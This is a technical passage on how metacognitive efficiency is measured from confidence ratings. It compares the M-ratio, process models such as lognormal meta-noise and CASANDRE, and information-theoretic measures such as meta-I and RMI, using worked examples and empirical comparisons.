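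Suppose that c is 0, σ_meta is 0.5, and the three criteria of a four-point scale usually lie at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A stimulus produces evidence of 1.2, so the answer is "S2" and the rating would usually be 3. If ε is 1, each criterion's distance from c grows by a factor of 1.65, the criteria land at 0.82, 1.65 and 2.47, and the rating is 2. If ε is −1, the criteria land at 0.30, 0.61 and 0.91, and the rating is 4. The answer is "S2" in every case, so the noise changes only the rating.

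The criterion at 1.5 varies three times as much as the one at 0.5, which is why strict criteria produce worse scores. For an observer with a d′ of 2 and a σ_meta of 0.5 who rates confidence as high or low, this model gives an M-ratio of 0.90 if the criterion usually lies at 0.5, 0.82 at 1, and 0.72 at 2, though the meta-noise is the same in all three cases. Difficulty has hardly any effect here. With the criterion at 1, lowering d′ from 2 to 1 changes the M-ratio only from 0.82 to 0.81.

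Shekhar and Rahnev compared their model with two rivals, using a variant of the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Their model beat one without any noise in the ratings by an average of 30 points per person, and one in which every criterion has the same amount of normally distributed noise by 17. The second rival also predicts that the M-ratio rises with stricter cut-offs, but it fell. Their model's advantage varied widely between people and was largest for those with low M-ratios, who presumably have more noise to explain. They also estimated meta-noise separately for five criteria and three contrasts, and found no reliable change with either.

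### Uncertainty about one's own uncertainty

Evidence of a given strength is worth more when it is precise than when it is noisy, so a good rater has to know how noisy the evidence is. Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2022), in *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate*, place the loss in this piece of self-knowledge. In their model, CASANDRE, confidence depends on

V_c = |V_d − C_d| / σ̂_d

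where V_d is the evidence, C_d is the criterion for the answer, and σ̂_d is the observer's estimate of σ_d, the standard deviation of the noise. The observer compares V_c with confidence criteria that stay fixed. The estimate σ̂_d is right on average but varies from trial to trial, following a lognormal distribution with standard deviation σ_m. Meta-uncertainty is σ_m, which Boundy-Singer and colleagues report as a fraction of σ_d.

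Suppose the evidence is again 1.2, the true noise is 1, and the confidence criteria are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the observer estimates the noise correctly, V_c is 1.2 and the rating is 3. If the noise estimate is 1.65, V_c is 0.73 and the rating is 2. If the noise estimate is 0.61, V_c is 1.97 and the rating is 4.

These ratings are the same as in the lognormal model, because dividing the evidence by a random number and comparing the result with a fixed criterion is equivalent to comparing the evidence with that criterion multiplied by the same number. With one level of difficulty and criteria that can take any position, the two models make identical predictions. Ratings from such an experiment therefore cannot show whether a person's criteria vary or the person misjudges their own noise.

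The models make different predictions when the noise changes within an experiment. If a fainter stimulus doubles the noise, evidence of 1.2 gives a V_c of about 0.6 and a rating of 2, whereas an observer with criteria fixed on the evidence scale would still usually report 3. Boundy-Singer and colleagues tested this part of their model on 19 people who had sorted tilted patterns into two categories at six levels of contrast. Dividing the evidence by the noise improved the fit for all 19, by a median of 1,180 AIC points. Letting the noise estimate vary from trial to trial also improved the fit for all 19, by a median of 285 points.

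CASANDRE also predicts that meta-uncertainty should grow with the number of noise levels in an experiment. An ideal observer can learn the size of the noise once and never misjudge it if it is the same on every trial, but has to estimate it afresh each time if trials with different amounts of noise come in random order. Meta-uncertainty did grow with the number of levels across six experiments with 160 people in total, which Boundy-Singer and colleagues regard as arguably their best evidence. However, the experiments also used different stimuli and procedures, and a stricter test would vary the number of levels within one experiment.

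Good self-monitoring means something slightly different in CASANDRE. V_c measures how reliable a decision is, meaning how likely the observer is to make the same choice again, and a reliable decision can be wrong. For example, someone with a strong bias towards "right" will repeatedly call slightly left-tilted stripes "right". High confidence in those answers is an accurate judgement of their reliability but an inaccurate judgement of their correctness. The two judgements coincide for an observer without such a bias in a two-choice task.

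### The model implicit in meta-d′

Rausch, Hellmann and Zehetleitner (2026) argue in *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* that meta-d′ implies a particular model of how confidence arises, although it was meant to correct for performance without assuming one. The implied model is visible in the fitting formula, which divides the area between two confidence cut-offs by the whole area on that side of the criterion. This gives the right probability if the observer discards the evidence behind the answer and rates confidence from a new, independent value, drawn from a truncated normal distribution that includes only values on the same side of the criterion.

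This model can produce odd results on a single trial. For example, strong evidence of 2.5 leads to the answer "S2". The new value must then lie on the "S2" side, but it could easily be 0.1, which would give a very low confidence rating. For a given stimulus, the strength of the original evidence makes no difference to confidence once the answer is chosen, because the answer determines only the side on which the new value falls.

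Rausch and colleagues simulated ratings from the truncated normal model and five others, and computed the M-ratio for each. The truncated normal model was the only one in which d′, the criterion for the answer and the confidence criteria did not affect the M-ratio. In each of the other five, the M-ratio depended on these quantities for at least some parameter values. In further simulations with parameter values fitted to real data, the correlations between the M-ratio and the three quantities ranged from negligible to very large, depending on the model and the values. A difference in M-ratio between two conditions might therefore come from a difference in performance or in the use of the rating scale, even if metacognitive efficiency is the same in both.

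*New look at computing meta-d′ for confidence judgements* (2024), from the Central European University, criticises the same calculation on different grounds. It extends signal detection theory to cases where noise is added or removed between the answer and the confidence rating. It finds that the standard algorithm is correct only when the noise doesn't change, so that meta-d′ equals d′. Otherwise, the algorithm exaggerates the difference between the two. When d′ is 1.16, for example, a meta-d′ that truly differs from d′ by 10% can appear to differ by 30%.

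Maniscalco and Lau's noisy-copy simulation, in which d′ was 2, shows a similar gap. The added noise raises the total standard deviation from 1 to √2, so the copy separates the two stimuli by 2/√2, or 1.41, standard deviations, but the fitted meta-d′ was only 1.07. Reading the M-ratio of about 0.54 as the share of sensitivity left in the copy would overstate the loss, because that share is 0.71.

Both criticisms apply to the size of departures from the ideal observer's benchmark of 1, but not to the benchmark itself. Most comparisons between people, tasks and conditions depend on these departures.

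### Which models fit human ratings?

How far the M-ratio misleads depends on which model is true, and Shekhar and Rahnev (2023), in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, made the broadest comparison up to that time. They fitted 14 models to three large datasets from two-choice visual tasks:

| Task | People | Trials each | Levels of difficulty | Best of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which letter is more frequent, X or O? | 59 | 3,350 | 1 | Lognormal meta-noise |
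| Does a striped patch tilt left or right? | 20 | 2,800 | 3 | Lognormal meta-noise |
| Do moving dots drift left or right? | 45 | 1,600 | 8 | Positive evidence |

The positive evidence model keeps a separate tally of the evidence for each of the two answers. The larger tally determines the choice, and confidence depends on that tally alone, not on the evidence for the other answer.

The weighted evidence and visibility model also did consistently well. It assumes that confidence depends partly on the evidence and partly on how visible the stimulus is compared with the experiment's average, so a clear picture raises confidence even when the evidence about its tilt is weak. Shekhar and Rahnev combined this idea with lognormal noise. The combined model, logWEV, fitted better across the datasets than the weighted evidence and visibility model, the lognormal noise model or the positive evidence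 model.

These results make lognormal noise a strong candidate, but they are not conclusive. Shekhar and Rahnev developed the lognormal model using the same striped-patch data, so its success there is not independent support. They devised logWEV after seeing how the other models performed, so it needs a test on new data. The ranking also depends on how researchers set up each model. Boundy-Singer and colleagues had found that CASANDRE explained the striped-patch data as well as the lognormal model did.

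Shekhar and Rahnev tested whether their comparison could identify the right model by simulating data from each of the 14 models and checking which one fitted best. They could tell most of the models apart, but much less easily with a single level of difficulty. For three models, the fitting procedure could not recover at least one parameter well, so that parameter would not be a usable measure even if the model fitted well.

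The main argument for keeping the M-ratio is that it can be a useful summary even if the model behind it is false. In the 2021 striped-patch experiment, it was the only one of four established measures that did not change with contrast. If two groups do the same task equally well and use the rating scale in the same way, any dependence of the M-ratio on performance or criteria does little to distort the comparison. If they differ in either respect, researchers need to show that this does not explain the difference in M-ratio.

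Process models can be hard to estimate. Fitting the lognormal model requires estimating every confidence criterion as well as the noise, and standard search methods often got stuck on poor solutions, so Shekhar and Rahnev wrote a special procedure. They did not fit the model to two of their datasets because 97 trials per person were too few. For CASANDRE, Boundy-Singer and colleagues simulated observers with known meta-uncertainty. The median estimate was close to the truth even with 100 trials, but individual estimates varied more than with 1,000, and errors in meta-uncertainty were correlated with errors in the confidence criterion. On human data, meta-uncertainty is less precise than the other measures.

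*Reverse engineering of metacognition* presents a modelling framework in which researchers can combine different components. Its reviewers asked whether such a flexible framework could support conclusions beyond the particular task and participants, and noted that the different versions performed similarly on real data. If several models fit equally well, researchers can't tell from the data which of their parameters describes the real loss of information.

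### One score from several levels of difficulty

Process models have a clear advantage in the many experiments that mix easy and hard trials, because a mixture of difficulties does not produce the single pair of normal curves that the M-ratio assumes.

Pooling easy and hard trials can inflate the M-ratio. For example, an ideal observer might report high confidence whenever the evidence is beyond ±1, on a task where half the trials are very hard (d′ = 0.5) and half are very easy (d′ = 4). The M-ratio is 1 for each half alone, but about 1.15 for all the trials together. Nearly all the errors occur on hard trials, where confidence is usually low, so the ratings separate right from wrong answers better than a single pair of evidence distributions would allow. To avoid this, a researcher has to compute the M-ratio separately at each difficulty level and average the results, which leaves fewer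 trials for each estimate.

A process model can instead have a different d′ for each level of difficulty and one shared value for the loss. Shekhar and Rahnev search for the parameters that make the observed counts most likely, as in the fit of meta-d′, but they include the answers as well as the ratings. They add up the log-likelihood over all levels, so the trials at every level contribute to the same estimate of σ_meta. CASANDRE works in the same way. For the experiment with six contrasts, Boundy-Singer and colleagues used 17 parameters per person: six for the noise at each contrast, six for the answer criterion, three for the confidence criteria, one for lapses of attention, and one for meta-uncertainty.

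This pooling is legitimate only if the loss is the same at every level. The separate estimates of meta-noise at three contrasts support that assumption for the striped-patch task, but it could fail for a task made difficult by memory load. Even a well-pooled score can depend on the experiment's design. If Boundy-Singer and colleagues are right that meta-uncertainty grows with the number of noise levels, the same person would score worse in an experiment with ten noise levels than in one with two, and we would learn little about that person's self-monitoring by comparing the two scores.

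## Can metacognition be measured without assuming a shape for the noise?

The M-ratio and the process models all assume that the noise in people's evidence or ratings follows a particular curve, usually normal or lognormal. This is plausible when people judge faint striped patches, but less so when they answer general knowledge questions, where they often either know the answer or guess. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, point out that confidence in such tasks can cluster at both ends of the scale, and that a measure built on the wrong curve may then be biased. Measures based on information theory, the mathematics of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, instead need only a count of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence.

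### Entropy and meta-I

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. If an answer has probability p of being right, the uncertainty about whether it is right, in bits, is

h(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pure guess between two options has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy is 0.88 bit for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, 0.47 bit at 90%, and 0 at 100%.

Dayan defines meta-I as the amount by which confidence ratings reduce this uncertainty:

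meta-I = H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)

H(correct) is the entropy before the rating is known, so it depends only on overall accuracy. H(correct | confidence) is the average entropy that remains once the rating is known, weighted by how often each rating occurs.

Dayan's worked example uses one participant's data from the easiest contrast in Shekhar and Rahnev's striped-patch experiment. Dayan split the ratings into high and low at 0.72 on a scale from 0.5 to 1, roughly the split that gives the highest meta-I.

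| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 415 | 5 | 420 | 98.8% | 0.093 bit |
| Low confidence | 440 | 138 | 578 | 76.1% | 0.793 bit |
| All trials | 855 | 143 | 998 | 85.7% | 0.593 bit |

The average remaining entropy is (420/998) × 0.093 + (578/998) × 0.793, or about 0.4985 bit. Subtracting this from 0.593 gives a meta-I of about 0.094 bit. The calculation doesn't use d′, a criterion or a curve.

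Meta-I measures sensitivity, so it still depends on performance. For an ideal observer with normal noise, it first rises with d′, because better evidence allows better ratings. Then it falls, because someone who is nearly always right leaves little uncertainty for the ratings to remove. Dayan therefore proposes two measures of efficiency:

meta-I1r = meta-I / (meta-I of an ideal observer with the same d′)

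meta-I2r = meta-I / H(correct)

In the example, an ideal observer with the same accuracy and no preference for either answer would have a meta-I of about 0.12 bit, so meta-I1r is about 0.78. Meta-I2r is 0.094/0.593, or 0.16. This participant's ratings are fairly good compared with what normal noise allows, but they remove only about a sixth of the uncertainty.

Meta-I1r is similar in concept to the M-ratio. Dayan found that the two were closely related across the experiment's 60 combinations of person and contrast, and that meta-I1r was about as steady across contrasts as the M-ratio. Its drawback is that it uses an ideal observer as the standard of comparison, which reintroduces the assumption that the noise is normal. Suppose an observer has the accuracy that goes with a d′ of 1 but always either knows the answer or guesses, and reports which. Its meta-I1r would be about 5, even though,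 like the ideal observer, it only reports the available evidence faithfully.

Meta-I2r doesn't use the curve, and Dayan prefers it when the confidence ratings draw on much better information than the answers did. He simulated an actor with a d′ of 1 and a rater who sees a noisy copy of the actor's evidence as well as some separate evidence. When the separate evidence went from weak to strong, meta-I rose from 0.10 to 0.62 bit, meta-I1r from 2 to 12, and meta-I2r from 0.12 to 0.70. The 12 is so high mainly because the actor is a poor baseline for such a well-informed rater. The 0.70 means that the ratings removed 70% of the uncertainty about whether the answers were right.

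### The least and the most that a response can convey

Meyen and colleagues start from a slightly different quantity, the information that the whole response (the answer and its confidence) carries about which stimulus appeared. In a balanced two-choice task, the stimulus has an entropy of 1 bit. They assume that observers always choose the likelier answer, so no answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. They replace each confidence rating with the share of correct answers at that rating. If that share is c, a response with that rating carries 1 − h(c) bits.

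Three observers can then all be right 70% of the time and yet convey very different amounts:

| Noise | What the observer can tell about each answer | Information in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Every answer has the same 70% chance of being right | 0.12 bit |
| Normal | The chance varies gradually from answer to answer | 0.18 bit |
| Uniform | 40% of answers are certain and 60% are pure guesses | 0.40 bit |

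With binary noise, the evidence takes only two values, so every answer is equally reliable and the response carries 1 − h(0.7) bits. With uniform noise, each stimulus produces evidence spread evenly over a range, and the two ranges partly overlap. Evidence inside the overlap favours neither answer, while evidence outside it identifies the stimulus with certainty.

The binary and uniform cases turn out to be the two extremes. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 50% to 55% adds less than 0.01 bit, but raising it from 95% to 100% adds 0.29 bit. For a fixed overall accuracy, an observer therefore conveys more by having some very reliable answers and some very unreliable ones than by having many middling ones. The widest possible spread is between guesses and certainties. For a balanced two-choice task with accuracy a, the bounds are

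least information = 1 − h(a)

most information = 1 − 2 × (1 − a)

Relative metainformation (RMI) is the position of an observer between these bounds:

RMI = (information − least) / (most − least)

Meyen and colleagues give the example of an observer who is 60% sure on two-thirds of trials and 90% sure on the rest, and is right exactly that often at each level. Overall accuracy is 70%. The less certain responses carry 0.029 bit each and the more certain ones 0.531 bit, for an average of 0.196 bit. The minimum at this accuracy is 0.119 bit, so the observer conveys 0.078 bit more than the minimum. The largest possible excess is 0.281 bit, so RMI is about 0.28. An observer with normal noise and the same accuracy would have an RMI of about 0.20.

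The 0.078 bit above the minimum is the same quantity as meta-I. Once we know which of two answers an observer gave, finding out whether it was right is the same as finding out which stimulus appeared, so the uncertainty that remains after the whole response is H(correct | confidence). In a balanced task,

information = 1 − H(correct | confidence)

least information = 1 − H(correct)

and the first minus the second is H(correct) − H(correct | confidence), which is Dayan's definition. RMI is thus meta-I divided by the largest meta-I that the accuracy permits.

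RMI also affects how accurate a group can be. Suppose three people, each right 70% of the time, answer independently and combine their answers optimally, weighting each vote by log(c/(1 − c)). If they all have an RMI of 0, their votes have equal weight and the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they all have an RMI of 1, each knows the answer 40% of the time and guesses otherwise. The chance that nobody knows is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, and the group then guesses right half the time, so it is right 89.2% of the time overall. With normal noise, the group is right 82% of the time. Meyen and colleagues prove that an RMI of 0 gives the lowest group accuracy and an RMI of 1 the highest, provided the members are independent and perfectly calibrated. They conclude that students who will sit a yes-or-no exam in randomly assigned groups should each learn a few topics thoroughly instead of many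 superficially, even if they cannot agree beforehand on who learns what.

### The same score in different formats

Under the assumptions of Meyen and colleagues, meta-I2r cannot come anywhere near 1 for someone who is right 70% of the time. The 30% of answers that are wrong must all come from situations where the answer has at least a 50% chance of being right. At best they all come from pure guesses. Half of those guesses succeed, so 60% of the trials must be guesses, and each guess leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. At least 0.6 bit therefore remains out of the original 0.881 bit:

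highest meta-I2r = (0.881 − 0.6) / 0.881 = 0.32

For any accuracy a, the ceiling is 1 − 2 × (1 − a)/h(a). It is 0.18 at 60% accuracy and 0.57 at 90%.

The ceiling disappears if a rating can show that an answer is certainly wrong. Someone who answers too fast and then notices every slip could give low confidence to all errors and high confidence to everything else, and meta-I2r would be 1. Dayan's well-informed rater is a milder example, with a score of 0.70, above the ceiling of 0.31 at that accuracy. In a two-choice task, if one answer is probably wrong, the other is probably right, so Meyen and colleagues would switch the answer and count the information toward accuracy. The separate evidence that Dayan's rater has would by itself give the right answer about 98% of the time. For the person who notices every slip, switching raises accuracy to 100% and leaves RMI undefined, because no uncertainty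 remains.

Switching is impossible with open questions. A person may be certain that "Canberra" is not the capital of New Zealand without being able to name the city that is. A meta-I2r of 0.30 is therefore close to perfect in a two-choice task with 70% accuracy, but means that 70% of the uncertainty remains in an open task where a perfect score was possible. This matters for the scores of language models on open questions, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 for four small models in one test by *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*

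The quiz player from the first section, who knows half the facts, knows which half, and guesses the rest, shows the effect of format on each measure:

| Format | Correct answers | AUROC2 | meta-I2r | RMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | not defined |
| Four options | 62.5% | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Two options | 75% | 0.83 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Meta-I2r falls further than AUROC2 as the number of options shrinks. RMI correctly gives the player a perfect score with two options, but not with four.

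The score is 0.69 because of how Meyen and colleagues extend their bounds to more than two alternatives. With several options, a response can rule some out as well as express certainty or a guess. In their example, there are four equally likely options and accuracy is 40%. The most informative observer always narrows the options down to two or three and is undecided between those, which conveys 0.65 bit. An observer who either knows the answer or guesses among all four conveys only 0.40 bit. The least informative observer always gives the chosen option a 40% chance and each of the others 20%, which conveys 0.08 bit. The quiz player never narrows four options down to two, so the score stays below 1. It is debatable whether that is a failure of self-monitoring or simply reflects what the player knows.

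Computing RMI with several options requires the probability of every option given each response, not just the confidence in the chosen one. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, explain that RMI therefore cannot be used for open questions, where a model gives one answer with one confidence score and the possible answers have no fixed limit. They use meta-I2r instead, sorting the confidence scores into eleven bins and treating each answer as right or wrong. They warn that dividing by H(correct) corrects for only one effect of accuracy, and they report the result alongside accuracy, AUROC2 and calibration error.

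### Confidence levels and small samples

All these scores depend on how finely people rate their confidence. Dayan considers this a strength. A rater who can tell answers with an 80–85% chance of being right from those with an 85–90% chance has more insight than one who rates them the same, and the M-ratio doesn't reflect the difference. In the striped-patch data, average meta-I kept rising as he increased the number of confidence levels from two to ten, especially at the lowest contrast. The gains then levelled off, long before the number of levels reached the roughly 500 positions on the scale.

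The same property makes it hard to compare studies that use different rating scales. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 who can rate only high or low, with cut-offs at ±1, has a meta-I of 0.085 bit. With a continuous scale, the same observer would have a meta-I of 0.117 bit. Meta-I1r is therefore 0.72 for the coarse scale, although the observer is ideal and the M-ratio is 1. Dayan notes that one could instead divide meta-I by the score of an ideal observer with the same number of rating levels.

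The position of the boundaries matters too. When Dayan replaced four unevenly spaced levels with four evenly spaced ones in his simulation, meta-I rose from 0.10 to 0.12 bit for the rater with weak separate evidence and fell from 0.62 to 0.60 bit for the one with strong evidence. A person who uses only the top of the scale can lose information in the same way, by giving the same rating to answers of very different reliability. Meyen and colleagues suggest collecting confidence on a continuous scale, so that the experimenter can set the boundaries openly. But an experimenter who picks the best boundaries for each person will also fit chance patterns in that person's data. Dayan suggests cross-validation, choosing the boundaries on some trials and computing the score on others.

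Chance patterns raise the scores even when the boundaries are fixed. If someone's ratings are unrelated to accuracy, the true meta-I is 0, but in a limited sample the share of errors will still differ a little between ratings. These differences all increase meta-I, whatever their direction, so they can't cancel out. With four rating levels and 50 trials, random ratings produce an average meta-I of about 0.04 bit, close to the 0.052 bit of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1. With 400 trials, the average drops to about 0.005 bit.

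Shuffling gives a simple correction for this bias. The researcher pairs the same answers and ratings at random, which destroys any real relation between them, and computes meta-I again. The average over many shuffles estimates the bias, and the researcher subtracts it from the original score. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* uses 2,000 shuffles for each estimate.

Shuffling estimates the bias for a rater with no insight, which may differ from the bias for a rater with good insight. Meyen and colleagues therefore treat the observed table as if it were the truth, simulate about 1,000 new data sets from it, and subtract the average amount by which the simulated scores exceed the original. *estimateMetaI* (Meyen, 2025) provides an R function that computes these measures with or without bias reduction. After correction, meta-I can be slightly negative and RMI can exceed 1, but resetting such values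 to 0 or 1 would bring back some of the bias.

No method removes the bias completely, and accuracy is itself an estimate. In simulations with 400 trials per data set, Meyen and colleagues found that when a sample overstated an observer's accuracy by chance, it tended to understate the quality of the ratings. A negative correlation between accuracy and RMI across people could therefore arise partly from sampling error.

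### Blindness to what the ratings mean

Meta-I doesn't depend on the labels of the confidence scale. If the participant in Dayan's example had swapped the "high" and "low" ratings, meta-I would still be 0.094 bit. Someone who reports high confidence in every error and low confidence in every right answer has a meta-I2r of 1, even though their AUROC2 is 0. Overconfidence is a milder case of the same problem, since meta-I is the same whether a person reports being "99% sure" or "60% sure" of a set of answers that are right 70% of the time.

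Meyen and colleagues accept that this may miss the essence of metacognitive ability, which is to give appropriate ratings, and suggest treating the scores as measures of the "potential for metacognition". They propose either requiring higher ratings to go with higher accuracy, as meta-d′ does, or scoring calibration separately. Their own result about groups depends on calibration, because the group reaches 89.2% only if each vote has the right weight. A group whose members misstate their confidence can do worse than a simple majority vote.

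### Do the normalised scores still depend on performance?

RMI has the same range, from 0 to 1, whatever the accuracy. None of the other five measures that Meyen and colleagues compared in simulations (meta-d′, the M-ratio, meta-I, meta-I1r and meta-I2r) had this property. In a later talk, *How to Interpret Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition?*, Meyen, Göppert and Franz say that the bounds separate the information behind the answers from the information in the ratings.

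A fixed range does not guarantee a fixed score, however. The ideal observer from the first section, who rates confidence as high when the evidence lies beyond ±1, has the following scores:

| | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 69% | 84% |
| M-ratio | 1 | 1 |
| meta-I | 0.036 bit | 0.085 bit |
| meta-I1r | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| meta-I2r | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| RMI | 0.13 | 0.27 |

RMI doubles when the task gets easier, although the observer's self-monitoring is perfect in both columns. Meyen and colleagues acknowledge that RMI rises with accuracy when the noise is normal, and advise reading it together with accuracy. They don't see this as simply a defect, because at low accuracy normal noise allows less of a distinction between good and bad answers than other kinds of noise would. Their view is reasonable if the aim is to describe what a response conveys. But if researchers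 want to compare how well two people monitor themselves, and the noise is roughly normal, RMI will be biased towards the person who finds the task easier. Meta-I1r varies much less with task difficulty, but it assumes normal noise.

In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, Fitousi (2025) tested measures of this kind on people. Two groups of 70 students judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. One group took the Glasgow Face Matching Test and the other the harder Kent Face Matching Test. Fitousi computed the M-ratio and three measures in bits. Meta-U is the information that confidence carries about the combination of stimulus and answer. Meta-KL and meta-J measure how far the distribution of ratings on correct answers differs from the distribution on errors. He left out five people in each group whose meta-d′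 was negative.

| Average | Glasgow test | Kent test |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per person | 336 | 160 |
| d′ | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| M-ratio | 1.44 | 2.83 |
| meta-U | 0.22 bit | 0.37 bit |
| meta-KL | 1.54 bits | 1.11 bits |
| meta-J | 4.15 bits | 2.54 bits |

Within each test, all the measures correlated with one another, with coefficients of at least 0.53 in the Glasgow test and 0.68 in the Kent test. Fitousi concludes that they capture the same underlying ability, but measures calculated from the same ratings could also correlate because they share sampling errors or a dependence on performance. A researcher comparing the two tests would reach opposite conclusions about which went with better self-monitoring, depending on the measure. The average M-ratio and meta-U were higher for the Kent test, and the average meta-KL and meta-J were higher for the Glasgow test. Different people took the two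 tests, so these results can't show which measure is right.

Another problem with meta-U is that it equals meta-I in two-choice tasks only if confidence depends on nothing except whether the answer is right. Fitousi treats the two as equal without this condition. Suppose someone rates their confidence 4 whenever they answer "same person" and 1 whenever they answer "different people", and gives both answers equally often. Meta-U is then 1 bit, because the answer fully determines the rating, but meta-I is 0 if both answers are equally accurate. In the Kent test, the average meta-U of 0.37 bit is higher than 0.32 bit, the most that meta-I could reach at any accuracy if every answer had at least an even chance of being right. Part of the average must therefore come from something else, such as a habit of rating one answer higher, errors that people noticed after answering, or the upward bias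 of a small sample.

Fitousi also proposes meta-I′, a version for tasks with many stimuli and answers. It measures the information that the answer shares with the stimulus and the confidence rating together. He equates it with meta-U, but meta-I′ also includes the information in the answer itself. For someone who is right 70% of the time in a balanced two-choice task and always gives the same rating, meta-U is 0 and meta-I′ is 0.12 bit.

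In a signed peer review of the paper, which the journal published, Matthias Guggenmos objects mainly that no descriptive measure, entropy-based or not, can isolate metacognitive ability from performance. He thinks only a process model can. He points to Fitousi's own simulations, in which the scores of observers with the same metacognitive ability varied with their performance. He also argues that the only advantage of avoiding parameters is that the measure is quick to compute, because the process that produces confidence almost certainly has parameters. He adds that the M-ratio at least varies surprisingly little with performance in real data, while nobody yet knew whether the same was true of entropy-based measures.

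Fitousi accepted the point and added a discussion of it to the paper. He argues that process models are hard to build for many tasks, and that few exist for tasks with more than two alternatives, whereas researchers can compute information measures for all of them. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Meta-I is a sound measure of how much a listener who knows the rater's record can learn from a set of ratings, and this use doesn't depend on any model. It measures the rater's ability only under further assumptions about what the rater could have known.

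Guggenmos also doubted that entropy-based measures could detect ratings that are better than the answers would suggest, and tentatively suggested that such ratings might even lower the score. Fitousi replied that his measures have no baseline that would define "better than ideal", but that they do increase across the whole range of M-ratios. Dayan's simulation supports him for meta-I, which rose from 0.10 to 0.62 bit when the separate evidence improved. Guggenmos had also never seen M-ratios in the range found in the Kent test, which Fitousi attributed to the small number of trials. If Fitousi is right, the M-ratio was an unreliable standard for validating other measures in that experiment.

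## How well do the measures hold up on human data?

Guggenmos and Fitousi disagreed partly because nobody had checked how information measures vary with performance in real data. Rahnev had already run such checks on 17 other measures. Nine already existed: meta-d′, AUROC2, gamma, phi, the confidence gap, the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′), the difference meta-d′ − d′, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty. Rahnev created the other eight by extending Maniscalco and Lau's correction to AUROC2, gamma, phi and the confidence gap. For each of these four, he worked out the value that signal detection theory predicts from a person's d′ and cut-offs. He then made a ratio version by dividing the observed value by this prediction, and a difference version by subtracting the prediction from the observed value.

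Rahnev chose six experiments from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments in which people rated their confidence. All six used two-choice visual tasks. Rahnev left out 58 of the 1,130 participants, including those with accuracy below 60% or above 95%, because their scores can be unstable.

| Task | People analysed | Trials each | What Rahnev used it to test |
|---|---|---|---|
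| Which letter is more frequent, X or O? | 70 | 3,000 over six days | Precision, confidence bias, reliability |
| Which of two patches contains stripes? | 22 | 1,000 | Precision, confidence bias, reliability |
| Which way does a striped patch tilt? (three contrasts) | 20 | 2,800 | Difficulty, confidence bias, reliability |
| Which square has more dots? (70 fixed levels) | 466 | 210 | Difficulty |
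| Which square has more dots? (continually adjusted) | 484 | 210 | Difficulty |
| Which way does a striped patch tilt? (changing rewards and odds) | 10 | 4,900 | Response bias |

### Damaging the ratings on purpose

A valid measure should fall when confidence ratings become less informative. Rahnev altered a few real ratings, lowering confidence by one point on correct answers and raising it by one point on errors. All 17 measures fell, and in the letter task the average meta-d′ went from 1.14 with the original ratings to 0.98 with 2% of trials altered, 0.84 with 4%, and 0.72 with 6%.

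Because the measures have different units, Rahnev calculated each measure's precision by dividing its fall by the standard deviation of its score across blocks of unaltered trials. Altering 2% of trials lowered the measures by an average of 0.35 standard deviations in blocks of 50 trials and 1.04 in blocks of 400. Changing eight ratings by one point in a block of 400 therefore lowers the score by about as much as it normally varies from block to block. Sixteen of the measures had similar precision, but meta-uncertainty had little more than half the average precision of the others in both experiments.

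This test is easy to pass. AUROC2 and gamma both pass it, yet they also rise when a task gets easier, and the test can't detect that fault.

### When only the difficulty changes

Rahnev next compared each person's scores on the hardest and easiest trials. The dot experiments had too few trials at each difficulty level, so for those he compared the harder half with the easier half. The table gives the average change as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. Positive numbers mean a higher score on easier trials.

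| Measure | Uncorrected | Ratio version | Difference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| meta-d′ | 2.47 | −0.18 (M-ratio) | −0.58 |
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Phi | 1.34 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Confidence gap | 1.81 | −0.23 | −0.55 |

By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one, so difficulty has a very large effect on the uncorrected measures. Dividing by the predicted value removes most of this effect but overcorrects slightly. All five ratios were lower on easier trials in all three experiments, although only 9 of the 15 comparisons were statistically significant. Subtracting it instead overcorrects more, and all 15 comparisons were significant.

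Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ fails to correct for task performance, as Guggenmos explains in *Measuring metacognitive performance* with the case of someone who picks confidence ratings at random. Such a person's meta-d′ is about 0 however easy the task is. When d′ rises from 1 to 2, the ratio stays at 0, as it should, but the difference falls from −1 to −2. The difference also falls, though by less, for anyone whose ratings lose a constant share of the information. If the M-ratio is 0.8 at both levels of d′, the difference goes from −0.2 to −0.4.

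The small fall in the M-ratio may come from the way people produce confidence. Suppose they base their ratings on a copy of the evidence with extra noise added. In Maniscalco and Lau's simulation of this process, the copy kept 71% of the original sensitivity. If a harder task doubled the noise in the evidence but left the extra noise unchanged, the copy would keep 89%, because the extra noise would matter less. Guggenmos describes an experiment by Bang and colleagues that fits this account. Several days of training made people's perception less noisy, and their metacognitive efficiency fell.

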